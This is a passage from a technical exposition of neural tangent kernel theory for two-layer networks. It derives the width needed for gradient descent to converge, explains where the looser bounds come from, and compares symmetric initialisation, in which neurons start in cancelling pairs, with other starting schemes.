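If every neuron stays within a distance R of its start, few activation patterns flip. The inputs have length 1, so w_r·x_i changes by at most R, and neuron r can switch at x_i only if |w_r(0)·x_i| < R. Since w_r(0)·x_i is a standard normal variable, this has probability at most 2R/√(2π). The entry H_ij changes only through neurons that switch at x_i or at x_j, so its expected change is at most 4R/√(2π). Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. Applied to the sum over all n² entries, it gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

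‖H − H(0)‖ ≤ Σ_ij |H_ij − H_ij(0)| ≤ 4n²R/(√(2π)δ).

If R = √(2π)δλ0/(16n²), or about 0.16 δλ0/n², this flip bound is at most λ0/4, and the smallest eigenvalue of H is then at least λ0/2. The bound counts every neuron that could switch within the radius R, so it covers all positions of the weights within that radius at once. The proof needs this because the path of the weights depends on their random initialisation. R does not depend on m.

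While the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above λ0/2, the error decays exponentially. The earlier bound dL/dt ≤ −2λ_min(H)·L gives

‖e(t)‖² ≤ exp(−λ0t) ‖e(0)‖².

Exponential decay limits how far each neuron travels. The speed of a neuron is at most (1/√m) Σ_i |e_i|, which is at most √(n/m)‖e‖. The error ‖e(t)‖ decays at least as fast as exp(−λ0t/2), whose integral over all time is 2/λ0, so

‖w_r(t) − w_r(0)‖ ≤ 2√n ‖e(0)‖/(√m λ0) = R′.

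Du and colleagues print this travel bound without the factor 2, which changes only the constant in the final width.

The last step resolves a circular dependence. The flip bound holds only while the neurons stay within R of their starting points, the decay depends on the flip bound, and the travel bound depends on the decay. Suppose that m is large enough to make R′ smaller than R, but some neuron reaches distance R from its start, and let T be the first time this happens. Up to time T every neuron is within R, so the smallest eigenvalue of H is at least λ0/2 and the error decays exponentially. The travel bound then puts every neuron within R′ of its start at time T, which contradicts the assumption that one is at distance R. Therefore no neuron ever reaches distance R, and the exponential decay continues forever.

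It is easy to assume part of this circle by accident. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, checked a version of the argument for smooth activations with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. The version first submitted for review assumed the bound on the neurons' movement. The corrected version derives it from the first-exit argument above.

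### Where the sixth power comes from

The condition R′ < R, solved for the width, reads

m > 163 n⁵‖e(0)‖²/(λ0⁴δ²).

The initial error adds one more power of n. With random output signs, each initial output has mean zero and variance 1/2, so for bounded labels ‖e(0)‖² has a mean of order n. By Markov's inequality it is at most of order n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. The width is then of order n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³), and its factors come from three places:

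| Source | Power of n | Power of λ0 | Power of δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed radius R, squared | n⁴ | λ0⁻² | δ⁻² |
| Travel per unit of initial error, squared | n | λ0⁻² | none |
| Initial error, squared | n | none | δ⁻¹ |

With n = 1,000 and λ0 = 0.1, and ignoring constants and δ, the allowed radius is λ0/n² = 10⁻⁷, while a Gaussian neuron's weight vector in 1,000 dimensions starts with a length of about 32. The initial error is about √n, so a neuron moves up to n/(√m λ0) = 10⁴/√m. For this to be below 10⁻⁷, the width m must exceed 10²². Setting the failure probability δ to 1% multiplies this width by a million.

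Making H(0) close to H∞ requires only about n²/λ0² = 10⁸ neurons, up to constants and a logarithm. Nearly all of the width serves to keep H stable during training. The same is true in Zhu's theorem, which has explicit constants. For 32 random inputs in 16 dimensions and tanh activation, it requires between 4 × 10⁸ and 9 × 10⁸ neurons for the start of training, and between 10¹⁶ and 5.5 × 10¹⁶ for stability.

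Because λ0 can shrink as n grows, a width bound stated in terms of λ0 can contain further powers of n. *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (Zou and Gu, 2019) replaces λ0 with a lower bound of order Δ/n², where Δ is the separation of the inputs, and the width becomes n¹⁴/Δ⁴. The extra n⁸ comes from the weakness of that lower bound. The bound of Karhadkar and colleagues removes this factor but has a higher power of 1/Δ.

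### Which steps are wasteful

The flip bound is the loosest of the estimates. Du and colleagues bound the spectral norm by the Frobenius norm, and that by the sum of the absolute entries. If all n² entries have size s, the Frobenius norm is ns and the sum is n²s, so the second estimate loses a factor of n. Song and Yang (2019), in *Over-parametrization for Learning and Generalization in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, kept all five steps and changed only the estimates.

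Markov's inequality is also weak here because it ignores that each entry is an average over independent neurons. Song and Yang used this independence through Bernstein's inequality, which shows that the probability of a given entry changing by more than 3R is exponentially small in mR. All n² changes are therefore likely to stay small together. The allowed radius rises to order λ0/n and no longer depends on δ. The required width falls to order n⁴/λ0⁴ times logarithmic factors, which is 10¹⁶ neurons in the example instead of 10²².

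To show that H(0) is close to H∞, Song and Yang replaced the entry-by-entry estimate with one for sums of independent random matrices, whose size depends on the data. With orthogonal inputs, a single neuron's contribution to the Gram matrix is diagonal, with entries 0 or 1, so a width of order log(n/δ) is enough for this step, without the factor n². Zhu estimated that a sharper variance term would reduce the width for this step about a hundredfold for 32 inputs. But such savings hardly affect the total width, because stability requires a much larger width than this step.

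The decay step allows for the worst case, in which the whole error lies along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. Marreddy and Liu (2026), in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, trained a five-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The loss fell quickly, while the bound based on the smallest eigenvalue stayed almost flat. They found that, outside the top few eigenvalues, the squared component of the labels along an eigenvector was roughly proportional to the square of its eigenvalue, while the squared component of the errors during training was roughly proportional to the eigenvalue.

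They explain the pattern with two inputs a small angle θ apart. The smallest eigenvalue is proportional to θ. If similar inputs have similar labels, the two labels differ by at most a multiple of θ, so the label vector's squared component along the slow eigenvector is at most of order θ².

Errors that decay faster move the neurons less. In the earlier example of two inputs with inner product 0.9 and equal labels, the error lies entirely along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.885. If H stayed at H∞, the integral of ‖e(t)‖ would be about 15 times smaller than the proof assumes. Since the required width grows with the square of the distance the neurons move, this alone would reduce it by a factor of more than 200. The theorem cannot use this reduction because it covers every set of bounded labels, including random ones.

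The travel bound is loose for a further reason. It charges each neuron with the full sum of the errors, as if the neuron were on at every input and all the inputs pointed the same way. The distance that all the weights travel together has a much better bound. Let J be the n × md matrix whose rows are the gradients of the outputs, so that H = JJᵀ. Gradient flow moves the combined weight vector at speed ‖Jᵀe‖, and ‖e‖ falls at the rate ‖Jᵀe‖²/‖e‖. While the smallest eigenvalue of H is at least λ0/2, ‖Jᵀe‖ is at least √(λ0/2)‖e‖. Each unit of distance therefore lowers ‖e‖ by at least √(λ0/2), and the total distance is at most

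√(2/λ0) ‖e(0)‖.

This is the distance for all m neurons combined. The root-mean-square distance per neuron is smaller by a factor of √m, so in the example it is at least 140 times smaller than R′. Zou and Gu attribute part of their improvement to a sharper bound on the path length.

### Smooth activations and the kink of the ReLU

The flip bound is probabilistic because the ReLU's gradient jumps at zero. A neuron close to the hyperplane w·x_i = 0 can change its gradient at x_i with a very small move, so the proof needs starting weights spread out enough that few neurons begin there. If the Gaussian weights have standard deviation κ instead of 1, the flip bound is multiplied by 1/κ and the allowed radius by κ. Larger starting weights allow more movement but also produce a larger initial output, unless the neurons start in cancelling pairs.

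For a smooth activation, H_ij is x_i·x_j times the average over neurons of σ′(w_r·x_i)σ′(w_r·x_j), and it changes gradually as the weights move. If |σ″| ≤ c₂ and the weights have moved a total distance D, the matrix J has changed by at most c₂√(n/m)·D. This change must stay below a fixed fraction of √λ0 to keep the smallest eigenvalue of H above λ0/2. Combined with the bound on the total distance, this requires m ≥ constant × n‖e(0)‖²/λ0², which is of order n²/λ0² for an initial error of order √n. In the example this is 10⁸ neurons. The start of training already requires a width of the same order, so keeping H stable adds almost nothing to the required width.

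Das and Golikov (2019), in *Quadratic Number of Nodes Is Sufficient to Learn a Dataset*, proved a threshold of this order, n² log(n/δ)/λ0², for activations with bounded first and second derivatives, such as the softplus, log(1 + exp(z)), a smooth version of the ReLU. Their failure probability contains a term that falls only as 1/log(2n/δ), and the width is proportional to the same logarithm, so halving that term doubles the width.

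Zhu's theorem is also for smooth activations, but it requires width of order n⁴/λ0⁴ because its proof tracks the neuron that moves farthest instead of the total distance. Zhu showed that this choice also affects bounds on the second derivative of the network's output with respect to its weights. The second derivative shrinks as 1/√m if movement is measured by Euclidean length, but grows as √m if it is measured by the largest movement of any single neuron, since all m neurons may then move by that maximum at once.

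Zhu also proves that gradient flow exists and is unique. The proof relies on the activation being smooth, so it does not cover the ReLU. Gradient descent with finite steps needs no such proof, because every update has a definite value.

### Finite steps and training both layers

With a finite step size η, Du and colleagues prove the decay by induction over the steps. For each input x_i, they separate the neurons that cannot switch at x_i within the radius R from those that can. Neurons of the first group respond linearly to the update, as in regression. The others add an error term that is small because there are few of them. For some constant C, the result is

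‖e(k+1)‖² ≤ (1 − ηλ0 + 2Cηn²R/δ + 2Cηn^(3/2)R/δ + η²n²) ‖e(k)‖².

A small enough R keeps the two middle terms small. The last term, which comes from the squared length of the step, requires η to be of order λ0/n². With these choices of R and η, the bracket is at most 1 − ηλ0/2. The travel bound doubles, but the order of the required width stays the same.

The allowed step size is very small. Song and Yang use η = λ0/(4n²), which guarantees that each step multiplies the loss by at most 1 − λ0²/(8n²). At that rate, with n = 1,000 and λ0 = 0.1, gradient descent would need almost four billion steps to reduce the loss a hundredfold.

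The term η²n² is loose because it allows for the largest eigenvalue of H to be n. That eigenvalue is at most the largest eigenvalue of XXᵀ, which equals n only if all the inputs lie on one line. In the experiments of Du and colleagues, with 1,000 random inputs in 1,000 dimensions, the largest eigenvalue of XXᵀ is about 4, and the series for H∞ gives λ0 near 0.25. According to the comparison by Zou and Gu, the number of steps needed is proportional to the largest eigenvalue of XXᵀ divided by λ0 in the analysis of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, and to n²/λ0² in that of Du and colleagues. For these data the two ratios are 16 and 16 million. The experiments ran for only 100 steps, so their step size must have been far larger than the theorem allows.

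Du and colleagues also proved convergence for gradient flow that trains both layers. Training the output weights adds a second matrix to H, which they dropped because it cannot slow the decay. But the factors a_r² in H now change during training, so they also had to show that no output weight changes by more than λ0/(16n²).

The gradient for a_r contains the activations σ(w_r·x_i), which are unbounded. The largest of mn such Gaussian values grows as √log(mn), which multiplies the required width by a factor of log(m/δ). This factor is about 50 in the example. The guaranteed rate of decay is unchanged.

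### A sufficient condition only

The proof does not imply that a narrower network will fail. Das and Golikov describe the threshold as mathematically sound but too loose, since in practice gradient descent reaches zero loss at far smaller widths.

Experiments suggest that the Gram matrix stays stable at widths much smaller than the proof requires. Du and colleagues measured the share of activation patterns that flipped and the largest distance that any neuron moved. Both fell as the width grew, as the flip and travel bounds predict.

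Lyu (2026), in *Checkable NTK Positivity and Finite-Width Gradient Descent for Scalar- and Vector-Valued PINNs*, tested this more directly on two-layer networks that learn to satisfy differential equations at sampled points. Each sampled equation serves as a training example, the activations are smooth, and gradient descent trains all the weights. Lyu did 770 training runs on eleven problems. In every run with more than 16 neurons, the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix was at least half of its reference value at every checkpoint. The loss decreased in all the runs. Lyu's theorem requires a width more than twelve orders of magnitude larger than the widths in these runs.

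The earlier example, with inputs 1 and −1 both labelled 1, shows how large the gap is when the output signs are drawn at random, as Du and colleagues do. The inputs are opposite, so λ0 = 1/2, which meets the proof's condition that λ0 be positive. Gradient flow fits both labels if at least one neuron with output weight +1 starts on each side of zero, because these neurons can grow until both outputs equal 1. A given neuron has output weight +1 and starts on a given side with probability 1/4, so the probability of failure is at most 2·(3/4)^m, which is below one in a thousand for m = 27 neurons.

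For δ = 0.001, the expression n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³) is about 10¹². A factor of 10⁹ comes from repeated use of Markov's inequality. Much of the rest comes from keeping every neuron close to its initial weights in the proof, although in this case a neuron on the positive side can grow to any size without changing H.

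## Symmetric initialisation: what it is and what it preserves

Symmetric initialisation makes a network's starting function exactly zero. With the independent neurons and random output signs that Du and colleagues use, the network instead starts by computing a random function whose outputs are comparable in size to the labels, so training has to undo this function as well as fit the data.

### The construction

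Let the width m be even. Draw m/2 hidden weight vectors w_1, …, w_(m/2) as independent standard Gaussians and give each an output weight a_r of +1 or −1. Then copy every neuron, keeping its hidden weights and reversing its output weight:

w_(r+m/2) = w_r and a_(r+m/2) = −a_r, for r from 1 to m/2.

At any input x, a neuron and its copy contribute c·a_r σ(w_r·x) and −c·a_r σ(w_r·x), which sum to zero. So f(x) = 0 at initialisation for every input, including those outside the training set. This holds for any activation, output scale c and distribution of the hidden weights.

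Symmetric initialisation makes the network's output zero, but generally not its gradient. The two neurons in each pair cancel in the output, but their derivatives are taken with respect to different weights, w_r and w_(r+m/2), and so do not cancel. The initial weights are therefore a stationary point only if the labels happen to make the gradient zero.

The expected Gram matrix also stays the same. The output signs drop out of H, and a neuron and its copy are on at the same inputs. Each pair therefore adds the same term twice, and

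H_ij(0) = (x_i·x_j) × (the share of the m/2 distinct neurons that are on at both x_i and x_j).

The expected value is again H∞_ij. Symmetric initialisation also preserves the expected value of the second matrix that appears when training changes the output weights too, because that matrix's entries do not depend on the output signs.

The drawback of symmetric initialisation is that H(0) averages over only m/2 independent neurons. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the m/2 distinct terms, so its bound on the distance from H(0) to H∞ grows by a factor of √2, and the width needed for this step doubles, from 256 to 512 times n² log(n/δ)/λ0². The bound on flipped activation patterns from Markov's inequality doesn't change, because it uses only expected values, which are the same whether or not the neurons are independent.

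The duplication also halves the number of useful directions in weight space. To first order, moving a neuron by v and its copy by v′ changes the output only through the difference v − v′. So the rank of H(0) is at most md/2 instead of md, and a network that stays near its initialisation can fit arbitrary labels only if md/2 ≥ n.

### One pair and one example

It isn't obvious that two identical neurons can do more than one neuron can. In a small example, the network has one pair of neurons with output weights +1 and −1, c = 1, and the only training input x has length 1 and label y = 1. Both neurons start with w·x = 0.8, and the step size is 0.1.

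The output starts at 0, so the error f(x) − y is −1. The gradient for a neuron that is on is a_r(f(x) − y)x, which is −x for the positive copy and +x for the negative one. After one step, the positive copy has w·x = 0.9, the negative copy has 0.7, and the output is 0.2. After the second step, these values are 0.98, 0.62 and 0.36. Each step multiplies the error by 0.8, and the copies converge to 1.3 and 0.3, whose difference is the label.

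As long as the two copies are active on the same training inputs, their updates are equal and opposite, so the sum of their weight vectors stays constant. In the example, this holds throughout training. If the copies had started at 0.3, the negative copy would have reached zero and switched off when the output was 0.6, and the positive copy would have fitted the rest alone at half the rate.

If both copies have output weight +1 instead, the initial output is 1.6 and the error is 0.6. Both gradients are 0.6x, so both copies move to 0.74. Neurons with identical weights receive identical updates at every step, so the copies never separate. A network made of such pairs behaves like one with m/2 neurons and doubled output weights. The pair also cannot fit a negative label because both output weights are positive, whereas the pair with opposite signs can fit a label of either sign.

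If training also changes the output weights, the two copies' output weights move in the same direction. In the first step of the example, each increases by 0.08, to 1.08 and −0.92, so the copies then differ in both layers.

A pair helps fit the data only if it is active on at least one training input. If w·x is negative for every training input x, both copies have zero gradient and never move.

### How many pairs cover all the examples

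With orthogonal inputs of length 1, we can calculate exactly how often this failure occurs. The off-diagonal entries of H are zero at all times, so the error equation separates into one equation per example:

du_i/dt = −H_ii (u_i − y_i), where H_ii is the share of neurons that are on at x_i.

Suppose that y_i is positive and at least one pair starts on at x_i. The output there rises from zero towards y_i, so w·x_i can only grow for every positive copy that is on, and these copies stay on. At least half of the neurons that start on at x_i therefore remain on, and the error there decays exponentially to zero. When y_i is negative, the same argument applies to the negative copies. If no pair starts on at x_i, none ever turns on, because the other examples move the neurons only in directions orthogonal to x_i. The output at x_i then stays at zero. Gradient flow therefore fits the data if and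 only if each example with a non-zero label has at least one pair that starts on there.

A given pair is off at x_i with probability 1/2, so all m/2 pairs are off there with probability 2^(−m/2). The probability that this happens for at least one of n examples is at most n·2^(−m/2), which is below δ when

m ≥ 2 log₂(n/δ).

For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.01 this is 33.2, so 34 neurons are enough.

With independent neurons and random signs, each x_i needs a neuron that is on there and has the right sign for its label. A given neuron meets both conditions with probability 1/4, so the same argument requires n(3/4)^m to be at most δ, which takes 41 neurons. Pairs need slightly fewer, even though half the neurons are copies, because every pair contains both signs. In the earlier example with inputs 1 and −1, both labelled 1, random signs took 27 neurons to push the probability of failure below one in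 a thousand. With pairs, 22 neurons are enough, because gradient flow fails only if all m/2 pairs start on the same side of zero, which has probability 2^(1−m/2).

Orthogonal inputs are an easy case, but they require d to be at least n. A network with 34 neurons and 1,000 such examples therefore has at least 34,000 hidden weights. For other inputs, the same number of pairs covers every example with the same probability, but this no longer guarantees a fit, because fitting one example changes the outputs at the others.

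### Variants and their purposes

Several groups introduced the construction between 2018 and 2022, under different names and for different reasons.

Chizat and Bach (2018), in *A Note on Lazy Training in Supervised Differentiable Programming*, called symmetric initialisation the "doubling trick". They showed that training a network's linear expansion around its starting weights on the squared loss is the same as fitting the shifted labels y_i − f_0(x_i), where f_0 is the starting function. Doubling the neurons removes the shift by making f_0 zero. It also lets them reach the lazy regime by multiplying the network's output by a large factor, without scaling up a random starting function. A later version, co-written with Edouard Oyallon, calls the initialisation "symmetrized" and uses it in most of its experiments with two-layer networks.

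The antisymmetrical initialisation of Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, works for networks of any depth. It copies the whole network instead of one layer and trains

(f(x; θ) − f(x; θ′))/√2, with θ′ = θ at the start.

The factor 1/√2 preserves the Gram matrix exactly, since each half of the network contributes half of the original matrix. The doubling trick copies only the last hidden layer. In a deep network, this doubles the contribution of the last two layers of weights to the Gram matrix and removes the contribution of all earlier layers, because the gradient contributions to an earlier weight from the two copies have opposite signs and cancel. A two-layer network has no earlier layers, so the two methods agree up to the output scale.

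Nitanda, Chinot and Suzuki (2019), in *Gradient Descent can Learn Less Over-parameterized Two-layer Neural Networks on Classification Problems*, use symmetric initialisation to control the initial loss. They train classifiers with the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y f(x))), and allow any output scale c = m^(−β) with β between 0 and 1, including c = 1. With random signs and c = 1, the initial output would be of order √m, so the initial loss would grow with the width. With symmetric pairs, the initial loss is log 2 (about 0.69) at every width.

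Daniely (2019), in *Neural Networks Learning and Memorization with (almost) no Over-Parameterization*, pairs the neurons so that stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, behaves at first as it would on a linear model that starts at zero. The output weights are ±B for a rather large B. With larger output weights, the hidden weights can move less to produce the same change in the output, and because the pairs cancel, the initial output is zero however large B is. When both layers train, the expected Gram matrix divided by B² is the hidden-layer matrix plus 1/B² times the output-layer matrix, so for large B nearly all the learning happens in the hidden layer.

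Daniely's memorisation results concern random inputs. In *Bounding the Width of Neural Networks via Coupled Initialization* (2022), Munteanu, Omlor and colleagues credit Daniely with the technique and apply it to arbitrary inputs. This lowers the width required for the squared loss from order n⁴/λ0⁴ to order n²/λ0². Their analysis allows blocks of more than two identical neurons, but two are enough.

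More recent theory often uses symmetric initialisation for convenience. Cao, Guo and Shi (2024) write in *Generalization Analysis of Online Stochastic Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* that the zero output "considerably simplifies the theoretical analysis". Su and Yang had used cancelling pairs in the same way when they analysed targets in the leading eigenspaces.

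### Starts that look similar

Some other initialisations have similar names or goals but different properties. The table compares several for c = 1/√m and inputs of length 1. In the last row, κ is a number below 1 that multiplies the weights of both layers.

| Start | Initial output | Expected Gram matrix (hidden layer) | Independent neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent weights, random signs | random, standard deviation 0.71 | H∞ | m |
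| Independent weights, half the signs positive and half negative | random, standard deviation 0.58 | H∞ | m |
| Symmetric pairs | 0 | H∞ | m/2 |
| Subtracting the starting function | 0 | H∞ | m |
| All weights multiplied by κ | random, standard deviation 0.71κ² | κ²H∞ | m |

Balancing the signs without copying the hidden weights makes the positive and negative neurons contribute equally on average, but their random fluctuations do not cancel. The output shrinks with the width m only if the scale c decreases faster than 1/√m. With c = 1/m, for example, the output's standard deviation is 0.58/√m.

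Subtracting the starting function means training f(x; θ) − f(x; θ_0), with θ_0 frozen at the starting weights. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach did this for a deep convolutional network. The subtraction leaves all gradients unchanged and keeps m independent neurons, but every prediction also requires a pass through the frozen network.

Small initialisation makes the output small by shrinking the weights, but training is slow near the stationary point where all weights are zero. For κ = 0.01, the hidden-layer matrix is 10,000 times smaller than H∞, and training starts 10,000 times more slowly. Zhang and colleagues proposed their method partly for this reason. They also note that a very small initialisation can take the network out of the regime where the Gram matrix stays fixed. Setting only the output weights to zero also makes the output zero, but the hidden weights then have zero gradient at the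 start, so only the output layer begins to learn.

"Balanced" has another meaning in the literature on networks whose layers both train. An initialisation is layer-balanced if |a_r| = ‖w_r‖ for every neuron. This condition relates the two layers of a single neuron and does not make different neurons cancel. It is useful because, for a ReLU network under gradient flow, a_r² and ‖w_r‖² change at the same rate, so their difference is constant and a balanced neuron stays balanced. The initialisation of Dana and colleagues, with each output weight at least as large as the length of its hidden weight vector, relies on the same fact. An initialisation is both symmetric and layer-balanced if the two neurons in each pair have the same hidden weight vector w and output weights ‖w‖ and −‖w‖.

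### The error left by a random start

The starting function matters for predictions on new inputs, since training removes it fully only at the training inputs. To see what remains, suppose that the Gram matrix stays fixed during training. Write fit(v) for the function that training from a zero start would produce if the labels were v. Training from the starting function f_0 adds to f_0 the fit to the remaining errors, and fitting is linear in the labels, so the trained function is

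f_0 + fit(y − f_0(X)) = fit(y) + [f_0 − fit(f_0(X))],

where f_0(X) is the vector of starting outputs at the training inputs. The part in brackets is zero at every training input and generally not elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues proved this identity, and from it that a random start adds to the expected squared error on new data. If f_0 has mean zero, the cross term averages out, and the expected error is the error from a zero start plus the average squared size of the bracket.

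This extra error is easy to calculate when the output weights are frozen and the input x is orthogonal to every training input. All the kernel values between x and the training inputs are then zero, so training never changes the output at x. A symmetric network therefore predicts 0 at x, while a network with random signs keeps its random initial output, which is noise with a standard deviation of 0.71, comparable in size to the labels.

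With one-dimensional inputs, the remainder has a geometric description. Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, showed that a wide two-layer ReLU network, trained on data from which a suitable straight line has been subtracted, ends up close to the interpolating function g that minimises a weighted integral of (g″ − f_0″)², where f_0 is the network's function before training. This is the fit whose difference from f_0 bends the least, under that weighting. With a symmetric start, f_0 is zero, so the penalty applies to the bending of g itself. If the hidden weights and offsets also come from suitable uniform distributions, the result is the natural cubic spline, a standard smooth curve through the data. With a random start, the trained function keeps the bends of f_0 between the data points.

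In one test of their theory, Zhang and colleagues fitted ten points from the curve sin(4x) with a network that had two hidden layers of 5,000 neurons. The usual random start produced a curve that oscillated between the points, as their formula predicted, and the antisymmetrical start produced a much flatter one. In another test, on the Boston house-price data with 400 training examples and one hidden layer of 100,000 neurons, the antisymmetrical start trained faster and had a much smaller test error. In both experiments the initial weights were five or ten times larger than a common rule sets them. This enlarges the starting function and so favours the antisymmetrical start, which cancels that function.

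### Rates with and without the starting function

Chen, Li and Lin (2024), in *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel*, extended the identity to training that stops early, which is necessary when the labels are noisy. With a fixed kernel, learning a target f* from the starting function f_0 gives the same error at every stopping time as learning f* − f_0 from zero. They also proved that a wide enough network with the standard random start stays close to this kernel prediction at all inputs and all times. They call the symmetric start "mirrored".

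The difficulty of the problem therefore depends on how rough f_0 is. Chen and colleagues measure smoothness by a number s, which is larger when a function's components along the kernel's eigenfunctions fall off faster as the eigenvalues shrink. A target with s = 1 is one that the kernel can represent with finite norm. For a very wide ReLU network with the standard start, they showed that f_0 has a smoothness of only 3/(d+1). Subtracting it from a smooth target gives a rough one, and the squared error with the best stopping time falls only as

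n^(−3/(d+3)),

up to an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent, however smooth f* is. For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, they also proved a lower bound with the same exponent. With a mirrored start and a target of smoothness 1, the general bound for kernel regression that they use gives n^(−(d+1)/(2d+1)).

In ten dimensions these exponents are 0.23 and 0.52, so halving the squared error takes about 20 times as much data with the standard start and less than 4 times as much with the mirrored one. In five dimensions the factors are 6.3 and 3.6. In 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, the factor is about 10⁷⁹ for the standard start and still near 4 for the mirrored one.

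Their experiments with artificial data in five and ten dimensions agree with the direction of this result. They trained networks with 20 neurons per example, kept the lowest error over all epochs and averaged over 20 trials. The error fell roughly as a power of n for both initialisations, and faster for the mirrored one. The range of n was narrow because the width had to grow with n.

### Whether this carries over to practice

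A factor of 10⁷⁹ cannot describe real image classifiers, which learn well from tens of thousands of examples with non-zero starting outputs. To check whether the data might explain this mismatch, Chen and colleagues estimated the smoothness of the target functions for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (a set of clothing images). The estimates were far above 3/(d+1), which is about 0.004 for MNIST and 0.001 for CIFAR-10. According to the theory, the random start should then dominate the error on all three. They conclude that mirrored initialisation is better and that the kernel theory does not fully explain how networks perform.

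The argument for symmetric initialisation assumes a fixed kernel, so it applies less to networks that fixed-kernel theory describes poorly. But many guarantees that wide networks learn at the best possible rate assume a symmetric start, and in the kernel regime they would fail for the random start that most practitioners use.

Direct evidence from outside the kernel regime is limited but favourable. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers of 400 neurons on MNIST, using the cross-entropy loss and Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent. With the antisymmetrical start, accuracy on both training and test data exceeded 90% after one pass through the data, and training was faster than with the usual start. Their theory does not cover this case, because the cross-entropy loss has no minimum at finite weights. They found that the advantage is greatest early on, since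 the starting function shrinks during training. These results are weak evidence about large models, because they come from a single small network on an easy data set.

The size of the effect depends on the size of the starting function. With c = 1/√m and unit output weights, the starting function is comparable in size to the labels at every width, whereas with c = 1/m it shrinks as the network grows. More data also reduces the effect, because a function fitted at many points has less room to vary between them. Zhang and colleagues point out that a starting function with useful information about the target, such as one obtained by training on related tasks, can lower the error, so a zero start is not always best.

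A symmetric start also does not remove the other effects of large initial weights. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach trained symmetric networks with 50 neurons on 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions, with labels from a network of three neurons. Every run started with zero output, yet the error on new data rose with the scale of the initial weights until it levelled off at the error of the corresponding kernel method. With small initial weights, the neurons moved far from their starting points and the network predicted much better.

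## How a zero initial output lowers the required width

When neurons start in cancelling pairs, the initial output is zero at every output scale c, so one can choose c without increasing the initial error. Munteanu and colleagues used this to prove convergence at smaller widths for arbitrary inputs of length 1. For the squared loss, the required width falls from order n⁴/λ0⁴ to order n²/λ0². For classification, it falls from order γ⁻⁸ log n to order γ⁻² log n, where γ is a margin that measures how well the network's initial gradients can separate the two classes.

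### One inequality for the squared loss

The stability proof compares the distance that a neuron travels with the distance it may travel before too many activation patterns flip. To see where c enters, let H keep its meaning for c = 1/√m, so that its entries are x_i·x_j times the share of neurons on at both inputs. For a general c, the error equation is

d(u − y)/dt = −c²m H(u − y).

While the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above λ0/2, the length of the error vector e decays at least as fast as exp(−c²mλ0t/2). Each neuron moves at a speed of at most c√n‖e‖, so over the whole of training it travels at most

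2√n ‖e(0)‖/(c m λ0).

The flip bound of Song and Yang allows a distance of λ0/(8n). This limit does not depend on c, because a neuron's own weights determine whether it is on. The travel stays below the limit if

c·m > 16 n^(3/2) ‖e(0)‖/λ0².

With c = 1/√m, the left side is √m. Independent neurons with random signs produce initial outputs of order 1, so ‖e(0)‖ is of order √n. Therefore √m must exceed a multiple of n²/λ0². Squaring gives Song and Yang's width of n⁴/λ0⁴, up to logarithmic factors.

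Setting c = 1 increases the left side of the inequality from √m to m, but this doesn't lower the required width when the neurons are independent. Each initial output is then a sum of m random terms without the factor 1/√m, so ‖e(0)‖ grows to order √(mn) and the right side also increases by a factor of √m.

With symmetric pairs of neurons, the initial output is zero, so ‖e(0)‖ equals ‖y‖ at every scale. For labels between −1 and 1, ‖y‖ is at most √n, so at c = 1 the condition becomes m > 16n²/λ0².

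| Output scale c | Start | Initial error | Travel per neuron | Width for stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√m | independent, random signs | √n | n/(√m λ0) | n⁴/λ0⁴ |
| 1 | independent, random signs | √(mn) | n/(√m λ0) | n⁴/λ0⁴ |
| 1/√m | pairs | √n | n/(√m λ0) | n⁴/λ0⁴ |
| 1 | pairs | √n | n/(m λ0) | n²/λ0² |

The entries are orders of magnitude without logarithms. Pairing at the usual scale saves only constants and logarithms, so the improvement requires both changes.

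Rescaling the weights is another way to see this. Since σ(w·x) = (1/√m)σ(√m w·x), a network with c = 1 and standard Gaussian weights computes the same function as one with c = 1/√m and weights √m times larger. In the second network, the neurons move as far as they did in the old proof, but they start √m times further from the hyperplanes where they would switch on or off.

Munteanu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the learning rate, which no longer has to be a compromise between the initial output and the progress of training. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the inequality above shows the same gain under gradient flow, which has no learning rate.

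### What now limits the width

With a zero initial output, the required width depends mainly on keeping H(0) close to H∞ rather than on stability. Because the neurons come in pairs, only half of them are independent, and this condition takes about 512 n² log(2n/δ)/λ0² neurons. For n = 1,000, λ0 = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, that is about 6 × 10¹¹ neurons, while stability needs only 1.6 × 10⁹. At the usual scale, stability alone would need about 10¹⁸. The required width is therefore roughly a million times smaller, but still far larger than anyone would use to train on a thousand examples.

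A scale c above 1 would lower the stability requirement further, but not the total width, because H(0) does not depend on c. If c is large enough, no neuron flips, and the network only needs enough random neurons for the smallest eigenvalue of H(0) to be well above zero. For orthogonal inputs, order log(n/δ) neurons are enough by the matrix estimate of Song and Yang. Using pairs with a very large c would therefore be enough to prove convergence at that width, which agrees with the direct calculation for orthogonal inputs in the discussion of symmetric initialisation.

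The inequality needs only a small ‖e(0)‖, which subtracting the starting function also achieves. Unlike pairing, subtraction keeps all m neurons independent, which halves the width required at the start. With either method, a large scale has the disadvantage that the neurons move less relative to their starting weights, so the network behaves more like a linear model in its initial gradients.

### Finite steps

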